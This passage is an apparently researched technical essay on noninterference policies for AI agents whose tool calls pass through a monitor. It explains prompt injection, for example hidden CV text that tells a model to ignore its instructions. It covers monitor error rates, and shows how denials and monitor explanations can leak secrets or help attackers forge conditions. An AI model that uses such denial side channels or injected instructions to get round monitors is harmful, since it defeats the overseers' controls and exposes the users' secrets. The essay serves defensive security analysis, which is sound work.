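# Noninterference as a security policy for AI agents that learn from denied actions

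## Agents, tool calls and monitors

Noninterference is a computer security requirement that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982 for systems with several users. Roughly, it requires that what one party does or holds make no difference to what another party sees. If the first party holds a secret, the second must see the same thing whatever the secret is. Noninterference restricts the outcome, whereas many security rules restrict particular acts, such as opening a file. It therefore also covers indirect ways of learning a secret that nobody thought to forbid.

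AI agents are a hard case for noninterference. An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it act, for example by searching a database or sending a message. Agents make mistakes and outsiders can trick them, so the people who run them usually add a monitor, a trusted program that allows or denies each action before it happens. When the monitor denies an action, the agent usually reads the denial and tries something else. A guarantee about secrets therefore has to cover both the actions the monitor allows and whatever the agent learns from the ones it denies.

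### One turn of the loop

A language model only produces text. The usual way to turn that text into action is the agent loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines precisely enough for proofs. In this loop, a program sends the model a list of tools and the whole conversation so far. The model replies either with an answer for the user, which ends the run, or with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The program decides whether to run the call. If it does, it adds the call and the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation to the model.

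A model's context, *h*, is all the text it has received so far in a session. The model *M* uses this context to choose its next call, *c* = *M*(*h*). If the tool returns a result *r*, the new context is *h* followed by *c* and *r*, and the model chooses its next call from that. Within a session, a result can reach the model only by entering the context, but it can then influence every later call.

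The monitor sits between *c* and *r*. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, borrow the design from a 1972 study of computer security by James Anderson. The model proposes an action from a fixed list, a checker that contains no language model allows or denies it, and a separate component carries it out if allowed. If the checker is correct and every action passes through it, no model output can make a denied action run, even output shaped by an attacker. This guarantee covers only the denied action, not what the model chooses to do next.

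Monitors in commercial use are often less strict. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a second language model checks the riskier calls. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this model let through 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. No proof of noninterference can rest on a monitor with such errors, so to ask whether noninterference can hold at all, one has to assume a monitor that applies its rule without error and see what problems remain.

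The loop that Costa and colleagues describe aborts at the first forbidden call. Claude Code instead continues and returns the denial to the model as the result of the call, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Anthropic's reason is that the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, and ending the session at each such error would badly disrupt long tasks. Programmers who build their own agents with Anthropic's tools can also write the check themselves. In Anthropic's example, the check returns "deny" along with a reason, which the model can read.

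Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, after a denial the model receives the reviewer's rationale and an instruction to continue only by a materially safer route, or else to stop and ask the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The reviewer received 720 of them and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Seven denials is a tiny sample, but the designers plainly want the agent to react to them. Agents that react to denials are also becoming common. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans since August 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)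 mentions one customer, Gusto, where about a tenth of sessions include a denial.

A designer could in principle hide failures from the model. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, provides for both showing and hiding them. According to the protocol's *Errors*, a tool error is a result that the model reads and recovers from, while a protocol error never reaches the model. But an agent that never learned of a denial would have no reason to avoid repeating the call.

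### Prompt injection

Some of what enters the context comes from attackers. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads as data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may follow it.

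SQL injection was a similar weakness in databases, and programmers learned to prevent it by keeping commands and data apart. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equally good remedy. A model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates an instruction from a document. Developers mark which text comes from the system and which from the user, but Bhattarai and Vu point out that these marks are also tokens, which an attacker can imitate.

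Models have become much harder to fool. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests of that model found success rates of about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% for instructions hidden in content that agents process.

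Such figures cover only the attacks that somebody tried, but a guarantee must also hold against the others. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that use the command line, therefore tests its defence assuming that the attacker fully controls the model's output after an injection.

They also specify that the attacker cannot watch the exchange between the program and the model. But an agent that requests a page from the attacker's web server reveals the address it asked for, and other calls also have public effects. The observer, the party who must not learn the secret, therefore sees only certain allowed calls, known as visible calls. A silent denial is one that has no effect the observer can see.

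A proof has to treat the model as an opaque function of its whole context, because nobody can reliably identify the sentences that produced a given call or rule out that some sentence mattered. Costa and colleagues mention a method that looks for the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone, but they don't include it in their own system. Without such a method, changing one word of the context may change the call, and a proof can assume little about *M* beyond the fact that identical contexts lead to the same call. Even this holds only for a model without randomness, which Costa and colleagues assume when they state their security guarantee.

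### Labels and how they combine

Even if the model's internals can't be inspected, the program can track what goes into the model. Information-flow control does this with labels that mark how secret or how trustworthy data is. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a procedure in which the program labels everything the agent takes in, carries the labels over to whatever the agent makes from it, and checks them before each tool call.

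Labels cover both confidentiality, which concerns who may learn a piece of information, and integrity, which concerns how much trust it deserves. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep information from one request to the next, traces confidentiality to the Bell–LaPadula model, under which sensitive data must not flow to unauthorised destinations. Integrity goes back to Biba, whose rule is that untrustworthy data must not influence actions that require more trustworthy inputs.

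Two levels of each are enough here. Data is public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high), and it is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Costa and colleagues put the levels in order, L ⊑ H and T ⊑ U, where the sign means that data may flow from the left-hand level to the right-hand one. Public data may go into a secret report, but secret data may not go into a public one. When data with different labels mix, the result takes the lowest label that is at or above both. This is the join, written ⊔:

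L ⊔ H = H  T ⊔ U = U

A full label is a pair, with integrity first and secrecy second, and pairs combine part by part. If an agent reads a stranger's public web page and then a colleague's secret memo, the combined information has the label (U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U, H), meaning untrusted and secret. A set of labels with this sort of order and join is called a lattice.

Any part of the context may have shaped the model's output, so the output has to take the join of all the labels in the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem, and for now this cautious assumption is the only one available. But as long as everything the agent reads goes into its context, the context's label can rise but never fall, so one secret memo makes every later call secret and one email from a stranger makes every later call untrusted.

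With labels in place, the monitor's rules can be short. A call that sends data out may run only if the recipients are allowed to read data with the call's label. A call with serious consequences may run only if its label is trusted. Microsoft gives the example of a stranger who opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for material from a private one. Once an agent has read both the issue and the private material, its context is untrusted and private, so the monitor stops it from posting a public comment.

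This tracking follows the data that calls return, and a denied call returns none. The gap does not appear in Costa and colleagues' system, because a denial ends the run. They also state that their guarantee covers the data that calls carry but not what an adversary can infer from which calls the agent makes. If an agent continues after a denial, the denial becomes more text in its context, and it is not obvious what label that text should have. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap.

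### The records desk

In a simplified, invented example of the difficulty, a records desk holds files on people, sorted into sections. A public register lists the section each person's file would be in if they had one. Some sections are closed, and the list of these is also public. Every file in a closed section is sealed, and who has a sealed file is secret. All other files are open to anyone.

The desk's agent has two tools. It calls lookup(person) to request a person's file and post(text) to put a text on a public notice board. The observer sees only the notice board, so post is the only visible call. The monitor allows every post. It handles lookups in a closed section according to whichever of two rules the desk has adopted.

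Under the published rule, the monitor denies every lookup in a closed section, so it never needs to check whether the file exists.

Under the record-dependent rule, the monitor first checks the drawer for a sealed file on the person. If there is one, the monitor denies the lookup. Otherwise, it allows the lookup, which returns "no file".

Neither rule ever hands over a sealed file, and the denial has the same wording under both. Now suppose that a clerk asks the agent to look up someone called Lind, whose file would be in a closed section, and to post a reply to a public enquiry. The run goes like this:

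| Step | The agent's call | What enters the context | What the notice board shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lookup(Lind) | "denied" | nothing |
| 2 | post("About Lind: please apply in person") | "posted" | "About Lind: please apply in person" |

If the first step had returned "no file", the same agent with the same instructions would have posted "No file on Lind". The clerk's request is innocent, but the same request hidden in a stranger's letter could have triggered the same two calls. The table is consistent with either monitor. The desk may be following the published rule, or it may be following the record-dependent rule and Lind has a sealed file.

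The denied lookup returned no file and left the notice board unchanged. But the denial stayed in the model's context and changed the model's second call, and the observer can read the resulting notice. Noninterference requires that the secret make no difference to what the observer sees. Does an agent violate it by changing course after a denial?

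## What Goguen and Meseguer's definition requires

In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer complained that the literature offered many "security models" without saying what a security model was. They proposed separating the policy from the system. The policy is a requirement, such as noninterference, and doesn't specify a mechanism for meeting it. They model the system as a mathematical machine, so one can prove or disprove that it satisfies the policy.

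### The machine and the purge

The machine has a set of users, a set of states, a set of commands and a set of outputs. It starts in a state s₀, and two functions describe everything it does:

- do(s, u, c) is the next state when user u issues command c in state s.
- out(s, u) is what user u sees when the machine is in state s.

A command sequence w lists commands in order, along with who issued each one. If the machine starts in state s and runs the commands in w one at a time, it ends in a state written run(s, w). If it starts in its initial state s₀, an observer o then sees out(run(s₀, w), o).

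Let G be the group of users whose activity has to stay hidden from o. The purge deletes from w every command that a member of G issued and keeps the rest in order. G does not interfere with o if, for every possible w,

out(run(s₀, w), o) = out(run(s₀, purge(w)), o)

The condition means that o sees the same output at the end of a command sequence as if G had issued no commands. It must hold for every sequence, including those no sensible user would type, so a single sequence that fails violates it.

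The definition can also apply to particular commands. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F. If these commands do not interfere with a certain user and F did not exist at the start, the machine's output to that user must still indicate that F does not exist, even after other users have created or changed it.

As written, the condition compares w only with a sequence in which G did nothing. The observer should also be unable to tell one piece of secret activity from another. Von Oheimb shows in *Information Flow Control Revisited* that the condition already guarantees this for deterministic machines. If w and v differ only in G's commands, then purge(w) = purge(v). The observer sees the same after w as after purge(w), and the same after v as after purge(v), so the observer also sees the same after w as after v.

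### A desk that passes and a desk that fails

Before the records desk has an agent, a registrar issues the command `seal` to add a sealed file, and a clerk issues `post` to put up a notice. The observer issues no commands and sees only the number on the latest notice, or 0 if the board is empty. The registrar's activity is secret, so the purge deletes every `seal` command.

At the separate-numbers desk, the state is a pair (f, n), where f is the number of sealed files and n is the number on the latest notice. The seal command adds 1 to f, and the post command adds 1 to n.

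The shared-numbers desk takes the numbers for files and notices from a single series. Its state is (k, n), where k is the last number used and n is again the number on the latest notice. The command seal adds 1 to k. The command post adds 1 to k and then sets n to the new k.

Let w be seal, post, seal, post. Then purge(w) is post, post.

| Desk | Sequence | States | Observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
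| Separate numbers | w | (0,0) → (1,0) → (1,1) → (2,1) → (2,2) | 2 |
| Separate numbers | purge(w) | (0,0) → (0,1) → (0,2) | 2 |
| Shared numbers | w | (0,0) → (1,0) → (2,2) → (3,2) → (4,4) | 4 |
| Shared numbers | purge(w) | (0,0) → (1,1) → (2,2) | 2 |

The separate-numbers desk passes for every w, because n counts only the post commands, which the purge does not remove. The shared-numbers desk fails, because n is 4 after this w and 2 after the purged version. Someone who knows how the desk assigns numbers and sees notices 2 and 4 go up can infer that the registrar sealed a file before each one.

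Nobody opened a sealed file, so a rule about who may open files would not have caught the fault. In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues mention a similar fault in operating systems. If programs draw memory from a shared allocator, one program can infer how much another is using.

The seal command alone changes nothing the observer can see, so both desks still show 0 after a single seal. The shared-numbers desk leaks only when the clerk next posts something, so watching the board during the secret action would not reveal the fault.

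### Denied commands and the capability table

Goguen and Meseguer build permissions into the function do. If user u lacks permission for command c, the machine can stay in the same state, so that do(s, u, c) = s. The pair (u, c) is still in the input sequence w. The purge works on the commands that users issued, whether or not the machine carried them out, so a denied attempt already counts as an input.

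Suppose the separate-numbers desk also displays a tally of denied commands on the notice board, and the registrar tries a forbidden command, shred. The tally is 1 after this one-command sequence and 0 after its purge, which is empty. The registrar has therefore interfered with the observer, even though the desk correctly blocked the command.

The commands of users outside G stay in the purged sequence, again whether or not the machine allowed them. If the clerk issued a lookup in w, the same lookup appears in purge(w), and the machine checks again whether to allow it. The definition does not guarantee that the result will be the same as in w.

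Permissions may also change over time, so the 1982 paper adds a capability table, which records who may issue which commands, and a set of commands that alter the table. The functions do and out may both depend on the table. The ordinary state and the table together form the state of a larger machine, to which the same definition applies. A monitor's rules are therefore part of the system being analyzed, and changing them can leak a secret just as changing a file can. In the paper's example of a policy about the table, only a designated security officer can have any effect by using the commands that alter it.

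When the table can change, a designer may want noninterference to hold only at certain times. Goguen and Meseguer call this conditional noninterference. They attach a condition to the assertion, and the purge goes through the command sequence w from left to right, deleting a command only if the condition holds for the sequence kept so far. They use this to require that a command issued without authorisation has no effect on what any user sees.

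Suppose Ann issues `open` without permission, Bob grants her permission, Carol does something irrelevant, and Ann issues `open` again. The purge deletes Ann's first attempt and keeps the second. All users must see the same thing after the three remaining commands as after the original four.

"All users" includes Ann. In this machine, what a user sees depends only on the state, so even a message on Ann's screen saying "denied" would break the rule. A coding agent that reads its denials could not satisfy it. But this rule is only one example of a policy, and the basic definition is more lenient. It restricts only what the observer sees, so an agent may receive any number of denials as long as they don't affect what the observer sees.

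Conditional noninterference had little influence. Zhang (2010), in *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference*, knew of no later work that had taken it up, and extended it with conditions that also depend on future commands.

### From single steps to whole runs

Nobody can test infinitely many command sequences one by one. *Unwinding and Inference Control* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1984) introduced unwinding, which replaces the claim about all sequences with conditions on single steps. The version here follows *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992), adapted to the notation above.

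One first chooses a relation s ~ t, meaning that states s and t look alike to the observer. It must be an equivalence relation, so every state is like itself, t is like s whenever s is like t, and two states that are both like a third are like each other. Then one checks three conditions.

- Output consistency: if s ~ t, then out(s, o) = out(t, o).
- Step consistency: if s ~ t, then do(s, u, c) ~ do(t, u, c) for every user u and command c.
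- Local respect: if u belongs to G, then s ~ do(s, u, c) for every state s and command c.

Output consistency means that the observer sees the same output in any two states treated as equivalent. Step consistency means that the same command, issued in two equivalent states, leads to two equivalent states. Local respect means that a secret command always leaves the machine in a state equivalent to the one it was in before.

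These conditions imply that if s ~ t, then run(s, w) ~ run(t, purge(w)) for every w. The proof is by induction on the length of w. For the empty sequence, neither machine changes state, so the claim follows from s ~ t. Now suppose the claim holds for all sequences of length n, and put one more command (u, c) in front of such a sequence w.

If u is not in G, the purge keeps the command, and the two machines move to do(s, u, c) and do(t, u, c). These states are alike by step consistency, so the claim for w applies to the rest of the run.

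If u is in G, the purge deletes the command. The machine in state s moves to do(s, u, c), while the other stays in t. By local respect, do(s, u, c) ~ s, and s ~ t, so do(s, u, c) ~ t. The two machines are again in states that look alike, with only w left to run.

Setting both s and t to s₀ gives run(s₀, w) ~ run(s₀, purge(w)). Output consistency then implies that the observer sees the same output in both states, which is noninterference.

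For the separate-numbers desk, let two states be alike if they have the same n. The output is n. Posting adds 1 to n in both states, and sealing leaves n alone. All three conditions hold, so the desk is secure for sequences of any length.

The same relation does not work for the shared-numbers desk. States (0,0) and (1,0) have the same n, but post takes them to (1,1) and (2,2), whose n differs, so step consistency fails. If states instead count as alike only when both k and n agree, post satisfies step consistency, but seal changes k, so local respect fails.

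No other relation would help. Rushby proves that every secure machine has a relation that meets the conditions. This relation treats two states as alike if no further sequence of commands could make the observer see a difference between them. So if no relation meets the conditions, the machine is insecure.

Rushby also uses unwinding to work out when access control is enough for noninterference. Suppose the state consists of named storage locations, and a fixed table lists the locations each user may observe and those each may alter. A command's result and any new values it writes must depend only on locations its issuer may observe. The command may write only to locations its issuer may alter.

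The table must meet two further conditions. If someone may alter a location that v can observe, the policy must permit them to influence v. And if the policy permits someone to influence v, v must be able to observe everything they can. If all the conditions hold, the system satisfies noninterference.

The word "fixed" matters because Bell and LaPadula's older security model came with rules for changing permissions, and two of these are known to leak secrets. Rushby attributes the leaks to the model not counting the permission table among the objects it protected. A monitor consults the same kind of internal data whenever it denies a call.

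Unwinding is now a standard technique, and much of the work that uses it is checked by computer. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) surveys computer-checked proofs of information-flow security for operating systems, software that runs several operating systems on one computer, and a simplified version of the Firefox browser.

### Why one run cannot settle it

"A denied call never executes" is a much simpler kind of claim than noninterference. A single run in which a denied call executes is enough to refute it. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such a requirement a trace property. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. Their examples include access control and a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file.

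Noninterference is not like this, as a third numbering scheme shows. At the even-numbers desk, seal adds 1 to k, while post adds 1 to k and 2 to n. On seal, post, seal, post, its states are

(0,0) → (1,0) → (2,2) → (3,2) → (4,4)

This is the same run as the shared-numbers desk's, with the same commands, states and outputs. But on the commands post, post, the even-numbers desk goes from (0,0) to (1,2) and then to (2,4), so the observer sees 4 with or without the registrar's commands. On this desk n is always twice the number of notices, so it satisfies noninterference, unlike the shared-numbers desk. An inspector who saw only the run they share couldn't tell which desk produced it.

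Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs a hyperproperty. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, and refuting it for a deterministic machine takes two runs with the same public inputs, one of them without any secret inputs, in which the observer sees different things. Clarkson and Schneider also describe how to check such requirements with ordinary methods, by running two copies of the system side by side and treating the pair as one larger system. "The two observers never see different things" is then a property of single runs of the pair.

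A complete log of one AI agent session can show that a denied call ran, but it can't show that a secret made no difference, because that depends on what would have happened if the secret had been different. A monitor that watches the session as it runs has the same limitation. It can still enforce a stricter rule about single runs that implies noninterference, and label-based rules are an attempt to do this.

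### What the definition takes for granted

The 1982 machine is deterministic, meaning the same command in the same state always leads to the same next state. A language model that picks its words partly at random is not deterministic, but later authors have extended the definition to machines with several possible next states.

The machine also accepts every command in every state, which Zhang calls being input-enabled. A denied command is therefore still a step, though it may well leave the state unchanged. An agent loop that aborts at the first forbidden call fits this model only if we add a halted state in which all later commands have no effect.

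Users are outside the machine, and the definition does not depend on why they issue commands. An analyst can treat an agent that chooses its next call based on a denial as a user or as part of the machine. In the second case, the agent's context becomes part of the machine's state. The 1982 paper gives no guidance on which to choose.

Everything the machine reveals has to appear in the function `out`. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users can presumably learn things by other routes, but do not try to describe those routes. They also set aside the problem of people who piece together a secret from facts they are each allowed to know.

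The definition allows no exceptions. Rushby gives the example of a device that encrypts plain messages before sending them over a public network. The messages affect what the device sends, so it violates noninterference however good its encryption is. Goguen and Meseguer had proposed a way to allow influence that passes only through an approved channel, but according to Rushby the proposal was incorrect, as they recognised in their 1984 paper.

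The remaining assumption, stated in Purdue University's lecture notes *Noninterference*, is that the initial state contains nothing sensitive. The definition needs this because the purge removes commands, so it can only hide information that arrived by command. At the records desk, however, the sealed files may be in the drawer before anyone issues a command.

Von Oheimb addresses this with a companion requirement called nonleakage. If two starting states look alike to the observer and to everyone who may pass information to the observer, the observer must see the same thing when the same commands run from both. Nelson and colleagues find both requirements in use among verified operating systems. NiStar's developers proved noninterference, which can hide even the fact that someone acted, while seL4's developers proved nonleakage, which protects the data but doesn't necessarily hide that someone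 acted.

A model of the desk can start with the sealed files already in the drawer or have the registrar put them there by command. Either way, the comparison is between one run in which Lind has a sealed file and one in which Lind has none, with all the other users' commands identical in both.

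## When a denial reveals a secret

A denial can make the runs with and without a sealed file for Lind differ in three ways.

Whether the monitor denies the call may depend on the secret. It does under the record-dependent rule, where the lookup fails only if Lind has a sealed file.

The monitor may also keep a record of denied calls that affects what another agent sees later. Suppose the desk stops all lookups for the day after three denials, no matter which agent caused them. The registrar's agent, which knows who has a sealed file, reads a letter with hidden instructions to request three closed files if Lind has a sealed file and otherwise to do nothing. The denials teach the registrar's agent nothing new. But when the clerk's agent later asks for an ordinary open file, it is denied if Lind has a sealed file and gets the open file if he doesn't. A call budget can leak a secret in the same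 way, and so can a single-use approval that a denied call uses up.

Or the monitor may deny the call in both runs but word the denial differently, or take longer over it in one of them.

### A test for harmless denials

What a denial reveals depends on what its recipient already knows. Let S be the set of secrets that might be true. At the desk, each member of S is one possible set of sealed files. If the secret is s, the recipient has a view v(s), which is everything it has seen before making the call. Assume that it also knows the monitor's rules. The secrets it still considers possible are

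K(s) = {t in S : v(t) = v(s)}

The recipient chooses its call from what it has seen, so it makes the same call whichever of these secrets is true. Let a(t) be the monitor's answer when the secret is t, including both the decision and the exact message. Once the recipient has the answer a(s), it can rule out every secret that would have produced a different one, which leaves

K′(s) = {t in K(s) : a(t) = a(s)}

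The denial reveals nothing about the secret if K′(s) = K(s), which holds exactly when a(t) = a(s) for every t in K(s). That is, the decision and the message must be the same for every secret that the recipient cannot already tell apart from s.

The proof has two cases. If the answer is the same for every t in K(s), the recipient cannot rule out any of them, so K′(s) = K(s). If some t in K(s) would have produced a different answer, then t is not in K′(s), and the recipient has learned that the secret is not t.

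The result also holds when the recipient considers some secrets more likely than others. If every secret still possible would certainly have led to the same denial, receiving it gives the recipient no reason to change the secrets' probabilities. A denial is therefore harmless if the recipient could have predicted it, word for word, from the rules and what it had already seen.

The clerk's agent doesn't know at first whether Lind has a sealed file. The table shows the reply it receives under the desk's two rules and under a third, which denies every lookup in a closed section but varies the wording of the denial depending on what is in the drawer.

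| Rule | Lind has a sealed file | Lind has no file |
|---|---|---|
| Published | "denied" | "denied" |
| Record-dependent | "denied" | "no file" |
| Blanket denial, two messages | "permission denied" | "file not found" |

Only the published rule satisfies noninterference. The agent could have predicted the denial by finding Lind's section in the register and seeing it on the list of closed sections. The record-dependent rule fails because the secret changes the decision, and the third rule fails because the secret changes the message.

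One way to fix the third rule is to send "file not found" whether or not Lind has a file, much as Goguen and Meseguer required a hidden file to look nonexistent. But that message is false when Lind has one. "No file is available to you" is true in both cases and reveals just as little.

Under the record-dependent rule, a second request for Lind's file brings a second denial, which is harmless because the agent already knows that Lind has a sealed file. Likewise, a denial can be harmless to a registrar who already knows about a sealed file but reveal it to a clerk who doesn't.

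The test concerns only the recipient, and what an observer can learn from the agent's later calls is a separate matter.

### When the rules are secret too

The published rule passes the test partly because the list of closed sections is public. If the list were secret, the denial would still reveal nothing about the drawer, but it would reveal that Lind's section is closed. The test can cover this case if each member of S specifies the monitor's rules as well as the sealed files. A denial is then harmless only if every set of rules the recipient considers possible would have led to it.

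Rules based on labels can also reveal secrets through denials. In an example from Bhattarai and Vu, once the agent has read something untrusted, a monitor denies any action that would read confidential material unless the user confirms it. Such a denial reveals that the requested item is confidential. This does no harm if everyone knows how the desk labels its files. But if a clerk labels a file confidential because of its contents, the denial reveals something about them.

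A denial reveals more when the monitor explains it. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who can read every message that the monitor sends after a rejection. In the paper's example, a landlord's notice raises the rent and also contains an injected instruction to pay a new account. The monitor blocks the payment. If it explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the agent looks for a second record and the attacker forges one.

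They measured the effect with a language model as the monitor. When the monitor gave the same fixed message for every rejection, attackers achieved their harmful goal in 30.3% of scenarios. When it wrote explanations under general instructions not to reveal too much, attackers succeeded in 39.3%, while the share of users' own tasks completed under attack rose only from 58.6% to 60.1%. The attack figures measure harmful actions, not leaked secrets, but they show attackers can use what a denial reveals about the rules.

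A fixed message can also make the agent less likely to finish the user's task. Man and colleagues trained a monitor's written guidelines against attackers who read its messages, then compared its tailored messages with a fixed one, keeping its decision guidelines the same. Among attacked runs with at least one rejection, the agent finished the user's task in 79.2% with tailored messages and 58.1% with the fixed one. Attack success was about 22% either way. So a careful explanation can help the agent without noticeably helping the attacker, though a monitor that fails this often can't support a proof.

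The test allows the monitor to explain a denial in any amount of detail, rather than send a fixed message, as long as the explanation draws only on what its reader has already seen. In the rent example, the trained monitor points out that the user's request covers the amount of the payment but not its recipient. This tells the agent enough to correct the call without giving the attacker a condition to satisfy.

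### Hidden rows

Database designers met the same problem decades ago. A multilevel database holds data at several levels of secrecy and shows each user only the data they have clearance for. *The SeaView Security Model* (Lunt, Denning and colleagues, 1990) gives the example of a table of flights in which Flight 1125 is secret, so a user without clearance doesn't see it. The designers have to decide what should happen if this user tries to add a flight with the same number.

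An ordinary database rejects the new row because the flight number must be unique. But the user sees no other flight 1125, so the rejection reveals that a hidden one exists. The insert leaks information in the same way as a lookup under the record-dependent rule.

SeaView instead accepts the new row and keeps both, an approach called polyinstantiation. The database then contains two flights numbered 1125:

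| Departure | Destination | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 17:30 | San Salvador | users with secret clearance |
| 19:25 | San Francisco | everyone |

The same can happen within a row. Flight 75 is public but its destination, Berlin, is secret, so users without clearance see a blank. If one of them fills in Paris, the database stores Paris alongside Berlin. In both cases the user gets the same result as if the database held no secret.

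The alternatives to keeping both values are worse, as *Honest Databases That Can Keep Secrets* (Sandhu and Jajodia, 1991) explains. The database must either reject the public value, which reveals that a secret one exists, or overwrite the secret value, which lets people destroy data they can't see. When someone with clearance tries to write a secret value over a public one, the database can reject the change without leaking anything, but then a legitimate user can't enter the data.

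But polyinstantiation makes a database hard to interpret. *Polyinstantiation Issues in Multilevel Secure Database Management Systems* (Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues, 1996) describes a table of starships with two entries for the Defiant, one for a secret military ship and one for a supply ship named by someone who did not know the name was taken. The Enterprise has three entries, one of them at the wrong level through an operator's mistake. In an emergency, an officer who needs to know which ships are near the front can't tell from the table which entries are real ships, which are cover stories and which are errors.

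The original SeaView design could also produce entries that nobody intended. Suppose the public entry lists the Enterprise as exploring at Talos, and a user with clearance records that it is really spying at Rigel. SeaView would generate all four combinations of the two missions and destinations. Someone has to clean up such entries. Blaustein and colleagues add that queries may run more slowly and programs written for ordinary databases may behave unpredictably.

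Sandhu and Jajodia propose to avoid duplicates with a special value, "restricted". Before entering a secret destination, a user with clearance logs in at the public level and marks the field as restricted. The database then rejects every attempt to change the field at the public level, and only someone with a special privilege can remove the mark. These rejections are harmless because everyone can see the mark and predict them, just as the clerk's agent can predict a denial under the published rule. But the mark reveals that a secret destination exists. Sandhu and Jajodia accept this because a trusted person decides when to place the mark.

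### Why harmless questions must go unanswered

Controlled query evaluation protects data that users ask about, whereas polyinstantiation protects data that they write to. *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, by Biskup and Weibert, traces the idea of protecting secrets by declining to answer to a 1983 paper by George Sicherman, Wiebren de Jonge and Reind van de Riet. The database keeps a log of what the user is assumed to know. Before the database answers a question, a program called the censor checks whether the answer, combined with the log, would imply a secret. If so, the database withholds the answer or lies.

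Biskup and Weibert use the example of a database of job applicants that must not reveal to an employer that a particular applicant has cancer. If the database's censor answered "no" for applicants without cancer and withheld the answer for the others, an employer who knew how the censor worked could read every withheld answer as "yes". The censor therefore has to withhold the harmless "no" as well.

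For a database that can answer every question with yes or no, the full set of rules is:

| Which answer would reveal a secret? | Correct answer is yes | Correct answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| neither | "yes" | "no" |
| only "yes" | withheld | withheld, though harmless |
| only "no" | withheld, though harmless | withheld |
| both | withheld | withheld |

The user knows the log and the list of protected facts, so they can work out which row applies. In the last three rows, the result is the same whatever the correct answer is, so it passes the test for a harmless denial. The published rule at the records desk works the same way. It also denies lookups of people in closed sections who have no file, so that a denial doesn't reveal whether someone has one.

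Some databases are incomplete, so the correct response to a query may also be "don't know". Biskup and Weibert prove that their censor for such databases is safe, meaning that for every protected fact, some other possible database in which that fact is not true would have given the user the same answers.

Biskup and Weibert prove this by building a second database that contains only what is in the user's log. It implies none of the protected facts, since the censor never let the log imply one. Where the censor withheld a "yes" or "no" from the real database because it would have revealed a secret, the second database's answer is "don't know". The user therefore gets the same responses from both databases only if the censor also withholds "don't know" whenever "yes" or "no" would reveal a secret. This adds three cases in which the censor withholds a response that would not have revealed a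 secret, and Biskup and Weibert show that no safe censor of this kind can have fewer.

Biskup and Weibert's standard is weaker than noninterference. When only "yes" would reveal a secret, their censor for incomplete databases still gives a truthful "no". An employer who is refused an answer therefore learns that the correct answer is not "no". They accept this because the database may not contain the information, but the censor fails the test above. Their standard also protects a fact only if it is true. To hide both who has a sealed file and who has none, a records desk would have to withhold all three responses.

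Such guarantees can also depend on what users may ask. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) examines a system that gives only the answers every optimal censor would allow. The paper proves that users can't distinguish the database from one without secrets if they may ask only whether certain facts hold together. The guarantee fails if they may also join such questions with "or".

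### Lying instead

A database that lies can answer every query, and the user may never notice. But keeping the lies consistent is difficult. Suppose the employer knows that an applicant has either cancer or AIDS, and both diagnoses are protected. If the database answers no when asked about each, the employer can tell that it is lying. To prevent this, the censor must also stop users from learning that at least one of several secrets is true, even when they can't tell which.

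Biskup and Bonatti (2002), in *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, compare lying, withholding and a mixture of the two, for users who know what is protected and for users who don't. Biskup and Weibert report that a censor can be less strict with users who don't know. Even for these users, Biskup (2000) finds in *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* that withholding can protect the same secrets as lying while giving more useful answers.

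Withholding also means that every answer the database does give is true. Biskup and Weibert consider this important in hospitals, where doctors and nurses choose medication based on the answers. It matters for agents too, because they may repeat a false answer in public. If the monitor at the records desk protected the secret by falsely returning "no file" for Lind, the clerk's agent would post "No file on Lind" on the public notice board, and the desk would have published a false statement.

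Both methods depend on an accurate log. An agent's context is a complete record of the answers it has received, which a database usually lacks. But it does not include what the model learned in training or what readers of the notice board know from elsewhere. The censor also has to work out what follows from the log. Biskup and Weibert assume that this is always possible, but in first-order logic, a standard language for stating facts and rules, no procedure can settle every such question.

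### Counters, locks and delays

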